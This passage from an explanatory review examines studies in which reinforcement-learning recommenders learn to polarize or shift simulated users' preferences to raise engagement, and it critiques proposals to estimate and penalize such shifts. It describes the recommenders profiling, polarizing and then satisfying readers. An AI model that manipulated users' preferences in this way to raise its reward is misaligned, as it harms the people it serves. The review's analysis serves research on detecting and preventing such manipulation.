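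If the polarization factor were always 1.1, the top of its range, seven right-wing articles would raise the strong-left reader's chance of clicking on a left-wing one from 40 percent to 78 percent (0.4 × 1.1⁷), but the simulation caps it at 75 percent. The seven right-wing articles would get 0.7 clicks on average, and the 23 left-wing articles after them would get 17.25. That makes about 18 clicks, compared with 12 if the recommender had shown only left-wing articles.

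The gain is much smaller if the factor is always at its average of 1.055:

| Right-wing articles shown first | Expected clicks from 30 articles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 13.3 |
| 7 | 14.1 |
| 11 | 14.8 |
| 16 | 12.1 |

Showing 11 right-wing articles first is best. By then, the reader is almost at the cap, and each further right-wing article mostly replaces a left-wing one that the reader would probably have clicked.

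The paper gives two values for the cap. In the main text it is 0.75, an arbitrary limit that Kasirzadeh and Evans imposed because it seemed unrealistic for a reader to click on every article from their own side. In the appendix's formal definition it is 1.0. The difference hardly matters for this reader, since with the average factor the best total is 14.9 clicks with a cap of 1.0 and 14.8 with a cap of 0.75.

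### Why the recommender used a table

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, the algorithm Krueger's group had tested on the prisoner's dilemma. They used the tabular form, which stores a separate estimate for each action in each state. Over 30 recommendations, the six counters can take about 1.95 million combinations of values, few enough for a table. Industrial recommenders have far too many states for this and mostly use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network produces the estimates.

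Tabular Q-learning provably converges towards the optimal policy, but deep Q-learning might settle on a good policy that does not polarize readers even if a better one would. If deep Q-learning had polarized no one, it would have been unclear whether polarizing readers was not optimal or the algorithm had failed to find the optimal policy.

Strictly speaking, the guarantee does not apply here. The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but the six counters leave out which reader is present and which polarization factors the simulation has drawn. They also leave out the order of events, which matters because a click on a left-wing article is stronger evidence of a left-wing reader if it came before the right-wing articles than after. The experiments offer better support, since Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender several times and got the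 same policy each time, with small variations.

### Profile, polarize, satisfy

Each training episode used one of the five readers, chosen at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the finished policy for 10,000 episodes with each reader and recorded how often it chose each source at each step. With the two left-wing readers, it went through three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it tried out centrist and left-wing articles, which gave it evidence about who the reader was.
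- For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, even though these readers click on only one in ten of them.
- For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the readers had become more likely to click.

The recommender learned the reverse with right-wing readers, polarizing them with left-wing articles, so its policy depended on the reader. For right-wing readers, though, the first two phases must overlap. The counters all start at zero, so the recommender has to begin the same way with everyone, and any left-wing article it shows to identify the reader will already polarize a right-wing one.

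The length of the second phase makes sense as a way to get more clicks. Suppose the recommender has used eight recommendations to identify a strong-left reader and has 22 left. If it shows only left-wing articles from then on, it can expect 8.8 clicks. With the average polarization factor, its best plan is to show six or seven right-wing articles first, which gives about 9.4 clicks. Seven articles is just under a quarter of an episode, close to what the recommender did. The gain is only about 0.6 clicks, far less than in the example with a factor of 1.1, partly because the recommender has less time left to benefit from the change.

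The centrist reader serves as a control, since no recommendation can change this reader's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that the recommender chose sources in proportion to the centrist's initial preferences, and they infer that it had recognized that it had no influence. A simpler explanation is that the recommender learned to keep recommending centrist articles when its counters showed many clicks on them, because this would usually have earned more reward. It could learn this without representing its influence. The centrist also has a different favourite source from the other readers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of influence.

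The three phases also appeared with four readers who were not used in training. Two were more extreme, with a 50 percent chance of clicking on their own side's articles and 5 percent for each of the other sources. The other two disliked the centre, with a 35 percent chance for their own side, 20 percent for the other side and 5 percent for centrist articles. The policy therefore does not depend on the exact percentages used in training. But the new readers followed the same polarization rule, so the test doesn't show how the policy would work on readers whose preferences change in some other way. A table is also only useful for combinations of counters that came up in training.

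### A baseline that polarizes by accident

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender's rewards with those of two simpler recommenders. One chose sources at random throughout. The other, which they call a baseline of a good policy, chose at random for the first third of the episode and then always picked the source with the highest average reward so far. This baseline earned about as much as the trained recommender.

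They find this worrying because a recommender could apparently do about as well without exploiting its influence, yet training kept producing one that exploited it. They acknowledge that the baseline may show a few polarizing articles by chance, but those articles have a considerable effect. Ten random recommendations include 3.3 right-wing articles on average, enough to raise a strong-left reader's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40 percent to about 48 percent.

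If the baseline always chose left-wing articles after its random phase, it would get about 11.7 clicks from this reader. Without polarization, the same choices would get 10. A simplified version of the trained policy, with four left-wing and four centrist articles followed by seven right-wing and 15 left-wing ones, gets about 11.4. These figures are rough because the baseline will sometimes pick the wrong source and the trained policy adapts to the reader's clicks. Still, they show that some of the baseline's clicks come from polarization, so its similar reward is poor evidence that a recommender could get as much reward without changing its readers.

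A fair comparison would keep the same eight trial articles and then show left-wing articles for the rest of the episode. That would get 10.8 clicks from the strong-left reader without polarizing them. By this estimate, polarization does get more clicks, but only about 6 percent more. Q-learning can learn to favor polarization even with such a small advantage, if training has made its estimates accurate enough.

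Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report the experiment that the second definition requires, which is to retrain the recommender in a world where recommendations don't change preferences and compare the resulting π′ with their π. Their code is public, and the change would be simple, since it only involves setting the polarization factor to 1 and training again. Separating the effect of influence from the small variations between runs would take several runs in each world.

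Retraining the recommender seems unlikely to overturn the result for left-wing readers. Once the recommender can tell from the clicks that a reader is strongly left-wing, each right-wing article it shows gets about 0.3 fewer clicks, so a recommender that could not influence readers would have little reason to show many in a row. The result is less certain for right-wing readers. A recommender without influence might well show them left-wing articles at the start to find out who was reading, and only retraining would show how many of the left-wing articles they saw served some other purpose.

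## How did a recommender learn to move users to where they are easiest to please?

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated readers who could become keener on their own side's news but could never change sides. Carroll and colleagues simulated users who could come to like anything, including the opposite of what they liked at the start. They also made some tastes easier to satisfy than others.

### Tastes as directions on a circle

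User preferences and items are both directions on a circle, which is divided into 36 bins of 10 degrees. *Engagement*, the value a user gets from an item, is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item at right angles to the preference and −1 for an item in the opposite direction.

The recommender shows the user a *slate*. This would normally be a list of items, but here it is a set of proportions, which give the share of the feed that comes from each bin. The recommender can choose among six slates, each a bell curve around a different direction with a standard deviation of 60 degrees. (The paper's list of the six centres is inconsistent, since it starts at 0° and 60° but ends at 260° and 320°.)

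The user then picks an item. For a user with preference u, the choice model is

P(item x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β·cos(x − u))

This is a version of the conditional logit model, a standard tool for describing choices. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow preferences. At β = 0, the user picks items in proportion to how common they are, regardless of their content. If every direction is equally common, a user with β = 1 is about seven times as likely to pick a perfect match as its exact opposite, and a user with β = 4 is nearly 3,000 times as likely.

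The simulated user has to pick an item, even from a slate they would dislike. Carroll's group call this unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing too much.

### How users choose their next preferences

A user first forms a belief about future feeds by cubing the share of each item in the current slate and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a slate is 60 percent politics and 40 percent gardening, the user expects future feeds to be about 77 percent politics. If it has equal amounts of everything, the user expects the same of future feeds. Carroll and colleagues base this on availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how common something is when examples come easily to mind. Cubing one of the recommender's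 bell curves reduces its standard deviation from 60 degrees to about 35.

The user then picks new preferences to suit the feed they expect. This rule comes from economics, where Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person who is considering a new worldview asks how good life would be with it, but judges this partly by the worldview they already have. In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write the value of a new worldview α′ to someone whose current one is α as

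(1 − λ)·U(α′, z(α′)) + λ·U(α, z(α′))

Here z(α′) is what the person would do with the new worldview, and U is how good that action seems from a given worldview. The first term uses the new worldview to evaluate the action, and the second uses the old one.

The version for recommender users replaces worldviews with preferences, and the action with the item that the user expects to pick. Each possible new preference gets a value, and the user picks one at random, with higher-valued preferences more likely. These users look only one step ahead, while the economists' model also covers people who anticipate how their later selves will change worldview again.

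Carroll's group set λ, which they call a flexibility parameter, to 0.9. Despite the name, a higher λ makes users less flexible because it gives more weight to their existing preferences, and Bernheim and colleagues describe a person with the highest possible λ as maximally inflexible. At 0.9, the simulated users judge a new preference 90 percent by their old tastes and 10 percent by the new ones.

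### A term that cancels in the published formula

The user's expected pick has to depend on their new preferences, as the action z(α′) does in the original theory. But in the formula that Carroll and colleagues printed, the user imagines drawing the next item from the expected feed alone, whatever their new preferences are. Every possible change therefore gets the same score under the old preferences, so that term, which has 90 percent of the weight, has no effect on which change the user picks.

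When the slate contains equal amounts of everything, the other term drops out too, because the cosines around a full circle add up to zero. Every new preference would then have the same value, and users would scatter evenly around the circle after one step. The reported users instead drift gradually towards places where choices are less random, a factor the printed formula omits.

The simulated users therefore probably predicted what they would pick from the expected feed if they had the new preferences, as in the economists' theory. This also fits the paper's verbal description, in which users trade off higher future engagement against engagement under their current preferences. Carroll's publication list links to code for some of his papers but not for this one. The calculations below assume that the pick depends on the new preferences.

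### Two places where users are easier to please

All users start with similar preferences, drawn from a bell curve centered on 130° with a standard deviation of 20°. The parameter β depends on where a user's preference is on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near these peaks choose less randomly than users elsewhere.

A user who chooses less randomly gets more engagement from the same feed. If the slate contains every direction equally, the expected engagement from one pick is the average cosine over the 36 directions, weighted by how likely the user is to pick each one:

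Σ cos(θ)·e^(β·cos θ) / Σ e^(β·cos θ)

This is about 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 4. A user at 80° picks something within 30 degrees of their preference 39 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a user at 270°.

The difference is smaller when the recommender centres the slate on the user's preference, with expected engagement of about 0.74 at 80° and 0.89 at 270°. A recommender that estimates preferences well can make up for much of a user's randomness by leaving out what they don't like, so it has less to gain from moving people to 270° than it would with an even slate.

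*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the study, used a recommender that makes users more predictable as its example of manipulation. The 2022 paper mainly discusses preferences that are easier to satisfy. In this environment, more predictable users are also easier to satisfy, because β controls both. Russell had linked predictability to extreme views, but here the designers assigned it to a position on the circle, 270°, that differs from other tastes in no other way.

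### How a feed can pull users to the far side

Left to themselves, users who start at 130° should go to 80°. It is only 50 degrees away, while 270° is 140 degrees away in the other direction, and old tastes count for 90 percent of a user's judgement. With equal amounts of everything in the feed, the value of moving from 130° to 80° is

0.45 × (0.9 × cos 50° + 0.1) = 0.30

and the value of moving to 270° is

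0.86 × (0.9 × cos 140° + 0.1) = −0.51

A user at 270° would enjoy their picks more, but by the standards of someone at 130° those picks would be terrible.

A recommender can change this comparison by changing what the user expects to see. The table gives the values for a user at 130° with two slates. The second slate is centred on 270° and is as broad as the ones the recommender could use. The figures for staying at 130° assume that β there is 0.5, an illustrative value.

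| Slate | Stay at 130° | Move to 80° | Move to 270° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of everything | 0.24 | 0.30 | −0.51 |
| Centred on 270° | −0.56 | −0.64 | −0.55 |

With the second slate, the user expects to see mostly content from around 270° in future. They would now consume it even if they kept their old tastes, so they lose little by learning to like it. Moving to 270° goes from by far the worst of the three options to slightly the best. Users pick their new preferences partly at random, so with values this close, many of them will move.

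Showing such a slate lowers engagement at first. With the same assumed β of 0.5, a user at 130° has an expected engagement of about −0.27 with it, compared with 0.67 for a slate centred on their own tastes. Once the user is at 270°, a matching slate gives 0.89, which is 0.22 more per step than a matching slate gave at 130°. Even if one slate centred on 270° moved the user all the way at once, it would take more than four steps to make up the lost engagement. Slates centred somewhere in between would lose less engagement and move the user less far. As with the polarized readers, moving the user benefits a recommender only if later rewards count.

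### What the myopic and long-horizon recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic and a long-horizon recommender with the same program. Both used proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a neural network with a memory of past interactions. The reward was the user's expected engagement. The only stated difference was the discount factor γ, which was 0 for the myopic recommender and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. Any difference in how they treated users should therefore come from how much weight they gave to future engagement, apart from chance variation between training runs.

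In these experiments, both recommenders trained directly on the simulated users rather than on a model learned from past data. Their training did not include the penalty on preference shifts that the group also tested.

Users who saw equal amounts of everything drifted towards 80°, though their tastes stayed fairly spread out. The researchers treat this as the outcome under a random recommender. An even slate gives users no reason to expect more of one kind of content than another, so the drift comes from the rule for how users' preferences change and from where the designers put the two peaks.

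The long-horizon recommender moved users strongly away from their initial preferences and concentrated them near 270°. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less. Average total engagement per user was 31 percent higher with the long-horizon recommender (7.49) than with the myopic one (5.71). Each average covers 1,000 simulated histories and has a standard error below 0.1, so chance differences between users cannot explain the gap. The standard errors do not cover differences between training runs.

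The group trained their user model on histories ten steps long. If the engagement totals also cover ten steps, average engagement per step was 0.75 with the long-horizon recommender and 0.57 with the myopic one. The 0.75 is below the 0.89 that a matching slate gives at 270°, as expected if users' preferences take some of those steps to reach 270°. The group report users' preferences over time but not engagement at each step, so their results do not directly show how much engagement the long-horizon recommender gave up early on.

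The myopic recommender gained nothing in training from moving users, so its effect on them may instead come from matching slates to their tastes. A user at 130° who sees mostly content from around 130° has much less reason to drift to 80°, because the expected feed already suits them. Their tastes then wander more at random, and some users may get close enough to 270° for that peak to attract them.

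Neither total includes a penalty for changing the user's preferences. An item that perfectly matches a user at 270° has an engagement of 1, but it would have scored −0.77 with that user's original preferences at 130°. After a recommender replaces someone's preferences, satisfying the new ones adds as much to its total as satisfying the old ones would have. Carroll's group point out that converging on 270° is not necessarily desirable, because engagement is not the same as value to the user.

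### An environment designed to reward manipulation

The long-horizon recommender also had help that a commercial system would not have. To speed up training, the group gave it statistical estimates of each user's initial and current preferences, calculated using the true rules of the simulation. They note that these estimates do not change which policy is best, since the recommender could in principle work them out from the record of slates and choices. The estimates do make the best policy easier to find, and the small number of slates also helped.

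In their discussion of limitations, Carroll and colleagues write that they "chose the experimental setup such that an RL system would act on its incentives", and that real settings may not have this property. In the terms Krueger's group introduced, the designers made sure that an incentive to change users was present and that long-horizon training would reveal it. The result confirms that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find and act on that incentive in this setup, even when users give most weight to the tastes they already have.

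A summary by CITRIS, a University of California research institute, went much further, saying the study had revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs, mood and psychological state. The recommenders in the study interacted only with simulated users. The simulation did not include mood, and the only beliefs it gave users were about what their next feed would contain.

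## Can preference shifts be estimated before deployment, and penalized?

Carroll and colleagues built their simulated users mainly to test a way to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before a company releases it. The company could then score the predicted shifts and, if necessary, train the recommender to avoid them. The method learns only from the slates of items shown to users and the choices users make, both of which a real platform could record.

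### Learning preferences from choices

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that researchers can model preference dynamics with a ready-made rule or learn them from data. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), for example, uses a rule in which a user's profile moves towards each item the user consumes. Carroll's group wanted to learn the dynamics instead, because nobody knows the right rule for real people.

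They simulated 10,000 histories, each ten steps long, and used 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Each history lists the slates a user saw and the items the user picked. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, to take a history and output a *belief* about the user's next preferences. A belief gives a probability for each direction on the circle of tastes.

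The histories don't contain the users' preferences, so the network cannot learn by comparing its beliefs with the truth. Instead, the program uses the choice model to turn each belief into a prediction of the user's next choice, which the log does contain:

P(next choice is x) = Σ P(x | preference u, next slate) · P(u | history)

where the sum runs over all possible preferences u.

Suppose the network assigns a 70 percent chance that Dana is now a gardening fan and a 30 percent chance that she is a politics fan. When a slate contains equal amounts of gardening and politics, gardening fans pick gardening 90 percent of the time and politics fans pick it 20 percent of the time. The predicted chance that Dana picks gardening is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 percent. If her logged choice was politics, training adjusts the network to assign a higher chance that she is a politics fan.

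The group can then forecast what a new recommender would do to a user:

1. The network reads the history so far and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences.
2. The new recommender picks a slate.
3. The choice model gives the odds of each choice, and the program draws one at random.
4. The program adds the slate and the simulated choice to the history and returns to the first step.

Averaging over many such runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each future step, and no real person has to use the new recommender.

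### Why the designers have to supply the choice model

The network learns the preference dynamics, but the designers must specify how preferences lead to choices. Suppose a reader picks gardening over politics 73 percent of the time. In the logit model, this could mean that the reader values gardening one point more and chooses fairly randomly (β = 1), or values it only a quarter of a point more and chooses less randomly (β = 4). Both give the same odds, so which is true can't be determined from the choices alone.

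Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, describes this as a fundamental difficulty for both fields. The models it compares also rely on logit choice probabilities.

Carroll's group considered learning the choice model and the preference dynamics together. Baum–Welch, a standard algorithm for this, requires that the number of dimensions in the user's internal state be known and that the dynamics be linear. The group expected neither condition to hold for real people. They argue that assuming only a choice model is still an improvement on earlier studies, including those by Krueger's group and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, which also assumed the preference dynamics.

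Even with the right choice model, different beliefs about a user's preferences may fit the same choices. If Dana is equally likely to be a gardening fan or a politics fan, the predicted chance that she picks gardening is 55 percent. The prediction is the same if she is known to have mixed tastes and to pick gardening 55 percent of the time. A longer history helps, because a fan would keep making the same choice, but a reader whose tastes were drifting towards gardening could make a similar series of choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that it caused no trouble in their experiments. They had restricted beliefs to mixtures of four bell curves wrapped around the circle, which apparently ruled out enough of the wrong beliefs.

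### How good the estimates were

Because the group had written the users' rules, they could also calculate the best possible belief about a user's internal state from any history. This exact inference tracks every state the user might be in, gives more weight to those that fit the observed choices, and projects each one forward using the true preference dynamics. On the test histories, the network predicted preferences about as well as exact inference, although it had to learn the dynamics from choices.

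The network also did nearly as well when the researchers gave it a wrong choice model, in which β, the parameter for how randomly users choose, varied incorrectly around the circle. Larger errors in β made the results worse, but they also made the network less accurate at predicting choices. A company could measure this loss of accuracy in its own data and use it to compare candidate choice models.

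This was a mild test, because the false model still had the same logit form. The test does not cover someone like Bob, who clicks on political articles because his friends are in the photos. A company also can't use prediction errors to choose between two choice models that predict clicks equally well but imply different preferences.

Next, the group predicted, without any history, how 1,000 users' preferences would change under a random recommender. The predicted preferences looked much like the true ones. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a prediction about a recommender for which they had no training data, but the logs contained very similar data. In half of the histories, the recommender showed equal amounts of everything 80 percent of the time, exactly as the random recommender always does. By chance, about 400 of the 7,500 training histories would have contained only these equal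 mixes (7,500 × 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰).

Predicting the effects of a manipulative recommender is harder. It may show similar slates many times in a row to pull users towards one place. In the other half of the logs, the recommender picked a new direction at random at each step, which made long runs of similar slates extremely rare. The chance that all ten slates in a history from this half are centred within 30 degrees of 270° is less than one in ten million.

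### Two standards for a safe change

Predicting a change in preferences does not show whether the change is bad. Carroll's group chose some paths of preference change, called *safe shifts*, that they trusted enough to compare others against, without trying to define good and bad changes. They proposed that designers look more closely at any recommender that moves users' preferences far from these paths.

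They used two safe shifts. One is no shift, where the user keeps their initial preferences. They call this "very crude", since people's tastes change anyway. The other is the *natural preference shift*, the change a user would undergo with a recommender that shows items at random. Ideally, they would have used the way people's tastes would develop if people could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect such data. Showing items at random is an approximation that at least removes the recommender's control over what users see.

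Estimating a natural shift from real logs takes two more networks, because the people in the logs have already used some other recommender. One network infers a user's preferences at the start of the log from their choices. The other predicts how those preferences would have developed with random slates. This second estimate was somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

The measure of distance between a user's actual course and a safe one compares how much engagement the same items would give under each. If uₜ is the user's preference at step t, vₜ is the safe preference and xₜ is the item picked, then

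D = Σ E[cos(xₜ − uₜ) − cos(xₜ − vₜ)]

When a user whose preferences have moved from 130° to 270° picks an item that perfectly matches the new preferences, that step adds 1 − (−0.77), or 1.77, to the distance from initial preferences.

Despite its name, D measures how much better the chosen items suit a user's new preferences than the old ones, not how far the preferences have moved. If a user moves from 130° to 170° and picks items at 150°, D is zero because the items suit both equally well. If the user picks items at 130°, D is negative. A recommender can therefore get a low D by continuing to show people what they used to like, even after their preferences have changed.

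The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Write E for the total engagement by the user's current preferences, E₀ for the total by their initial preferences, and Eₙ for the total by the preferences they would have had naturally. Then

E − ν₁(E − E₀) − ν₂(E − Eₙ) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁E₀ + ν₂Eₙ

Setting both weights to one third counts all three totals equally. Carroll's group weighted them equally, so in effect they trained the penalized recommenders to maximize E + E₀ + Eₙ.

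### What the penalty changed

The group first trained and scored recommenders with full access to the simulated users and their true dynamics:

| Recommender | Current preferences (E) | Initial preferences (E₀) | Natural preferences (Eₙ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
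| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement and the lowest sum. Judged by its users' initial preferences, the items they picked had a total value of about zero. The measure therefore flagged the recommender that had moved users towards 270°. With the penalty, long-horizon training kept users much closer to their initial preferences and to the natural course.

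The penalty lowered the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The ordinary myopic recommender scored 5.71, so a company that adopted the penalty would lose the gain in engagement that makes long-horizon training attractive. Oddly, the penalty raised the myopic recommender's engagement. The penalized myopic recommender maximizes the sum at each step without regard to later steps, and the group call its behaviour "somewhat arbitrary".

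The penalized long-horizon recommender also scored higher when judged by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). Its users were choosing items that suited their old tastes better than their present ones, as one would expect from the formula for D. The group had warned against a recommender that actively tries to keep preferences static, and they combined several standards partly to avoid this, but in this experiment the combination still favoured initial preferences.

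The recommender with the highest sum, 16.05, was trained to maximize that sum, so its score shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that users were better off. Plots of users' preferences over time support the result, but they show only that users stayed near the two courses that the objective rewards. A more independent test would train a recommender with one safe shift and score it by a standard not used in training.

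In practice a company would not know the true dynamics, so the group also trained recommenders on the learned network and then tried them on the original simulated users. They scored every long-horizon recommender twice, once with the true dynamics and once with the network's estimates:

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on the users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
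| Penalized, trained on the users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the network | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on the network | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The best evidence for the method is that training the penalized recommender on the network instead of the simulated users lowered its true sum by only 3 percent, from 16.05 to 15.52. However, the recommenders also received estimates based on the true rules, and the paper describes no exception for those trained on the network, so part of the success may depend on information that no platform would have.

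The estimated sums are least accurate for the two unpenalized recommenders, and they are too favourable to both. For the one trained on the users, the network estimated engagement by natural preferences at 2.05, when it was −1.09, and current engagement at 5.58, when it was 7.49. The network would make both errors if it underestimated how much the recommender would change people's preferences, which is likely when the logs contain so few long runs of similar slates. A company relying on these estimates would still prefer the penalized recommenders, but it would underestimate the harm from the others.

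The estimates correctly rank penalized recommenders above unpenalized ones, but they reverse the order of the two penalized recommenders. The one trained on the network does better by the network's estimates, while the one trained on the simulated users does better when measured on those users. Carroll and colleagues write that the estimates preserve the ranking of the recommenders, but this is true only of the ranking of penalized over unpenalized.

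### Is a natural shift a good one?

The simulated users' preferences naturally drift towards 80° because of how the designers set up the simulation, not because the drift benefits users. The simulated content is also spread evenly around the circle, so random slates are balanced. On a real platform, random slates would depend on what people had uploaded, and there is no obvious reason to treat the resulting tastes as a neutral standard.

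Ashton and Franklin (2022) reply directly to the proposal in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They find the idea of penalizing the wrong kinds of shift promising, "but the execution is lacking". They object that some people welcome a change that a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a cooking app gave him a taste for them, the penalty would count this against the app, because his preferences would have moved away from where they started and, probably, from their natural course.

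Ashton and Franklin argue that designers can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they didn't like a certain film. A recommender could also ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. But Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might then learn to change the meta-preferences themselves. Their proposal would also require more information about people's minds than estimating preferences does, and even that simpler task depends on an assumed choice model.

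### When the standard of success can change

Two years later, Carroll returned to the question of which preferences to go by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cases where what counts as success can change. They call the result a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. It has these parts:

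- a set of states s of the outside world
- a set of *cognitive states* θ, which cover anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions a that the system can take
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) for the probability of each next world state and cognitive state
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

The same event can therefore have several values, one for each state of mind the person could be in. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

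In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his usual self. He values the two actions as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's usual self** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

If Bob's evaluations at each moment are added up, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher than leaving him alone when there are three or more steps. Over three steps, showing them each time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone gives 30. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have this kind of objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. They also prove a general version for two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the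 change raises the long-run average reward, as evaluated at each moment, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause it.

A short horizon isn't always safer. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets more engagement at first but makes readers trust the feed less. A myopic recommender would show it, while one with a longer horizon would account for the later loss. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

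### Eight answers, each with a flaw

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system changed them |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
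| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but preferences must follow their natural course | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can achieve |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which one |
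| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The fourth objective is close to the 2022 method, which the paper lists as a precedent. The objective works for Bob, whose natural self doesn't want conspiracy theories, but fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek has the ambition, greater than any other he holds, to be a poet, but he does nothing to pursue it. If an assistant pushed him into poetry, he would come to hate it. Without the assistant he would keep his ambition, so an objective based on his natural preferences would have the assistant push him into poetry and keep him there.

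The clickbait example has a similar problem. Readers would value clickbait more if they had never lost trust in the feed, so a recommender that follows their natural preferences keeps showing it to them after they have lost trust. The 2022 objective also counts current engagement, which would reflect Derek's unhappiness. But its other two terms use his initial and natural preferences, which both favour poetry.

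The ParetoUD objective is more cautious. It requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that no other beats on one reward function without doing worse on another. An educational app might pass if pupils would approve of its influence both before and after they had learned something. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone.

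No formula can settle such cases from the numbers alone, because it must treat problems with the same numbers alike, even when people judge them differently. The paper gives a second example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and a digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of them and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but disapprove of converting Bob.

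The analysis assumes that designers know every reward function and how each action changes it. Carroll and colleagues describe the 2022 study as the closest existing procedure for learning both, and point out that the assumption makes their conclusion stronger. Even with better estimates of people's preferences, designers would still not know which preferences to satisfy.

### Proposals since 2024

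Some later work questions whether preferences are the right target. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when a person's moral preferences change over time, the right response depends on why they changed. A system should ideally follow changes that reflect the person's well-formed views, but it might ignore other changes.

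In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on DR-MDPs but consider ParetoUD too conservative because it would often recommend inaction. Contrary to their claim, inaction does not always satisfy ParetoUD. It always passes the first test, but it fails the second if some other policy is better for one of the person's possible selves and no worse for the rest.

In their own framework, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit is on conflict between layers of preference, such as short-term wants, goals, identity and values. The designers choose how to measure this conflict at each moment, and the total over time must stay below a set tolerance. Another limit, called reflective endorsement, caps how much the person would regret the whole course of events when looking back at the end.

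These limits could allow a cooking app to teach someone to like mushrooms, which the 2022 penalty would discourage. But reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, so Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of how his preferences had changed. Kanwal and Tran therefore also call for limits on manipulation. Someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation and how much regret or inner conflict is acceptable. They present the framework as a starting point for further work, not a complete formalization.

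## Why did these researchers not use an existing simulation platform?

None of the three papers gives a reason. By the time the last one appeared, there were several simulation platforms, software packages with ready-made parts for building simulated users and recommenders. The likely reasons have to be inferred from the dates and from what the platforms could do.

Carroll and colleagues come closest to giving an explanation. They cite RecSim, a Google platform introduced by Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), as one of several simulators with hand-written rules for how users change. They prefer to learn such rules from data, but that is no reason to avoid RecSim, since their own test users also had hand-written rules. Their choice model also follows earlier work by several of RecSim's developers, and RecSim includes a model of the same kind.

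RecSim appeared in September 2019. Krueger and colleagues had presented an early version of their project on 6 May that year, so they must have started without it. But their abstract mentions one simple test environment and no news service. If they built the news service later, RecSim may already have been available, since their full paper came out a year after RecSim. Timing can't explain the other two cases, because Kasirzadeh and Evans first posted their paper in September 2021, six months after RecSim's successor appeared, and the Carroll study followed in 2022.

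### What the platforms' users were like

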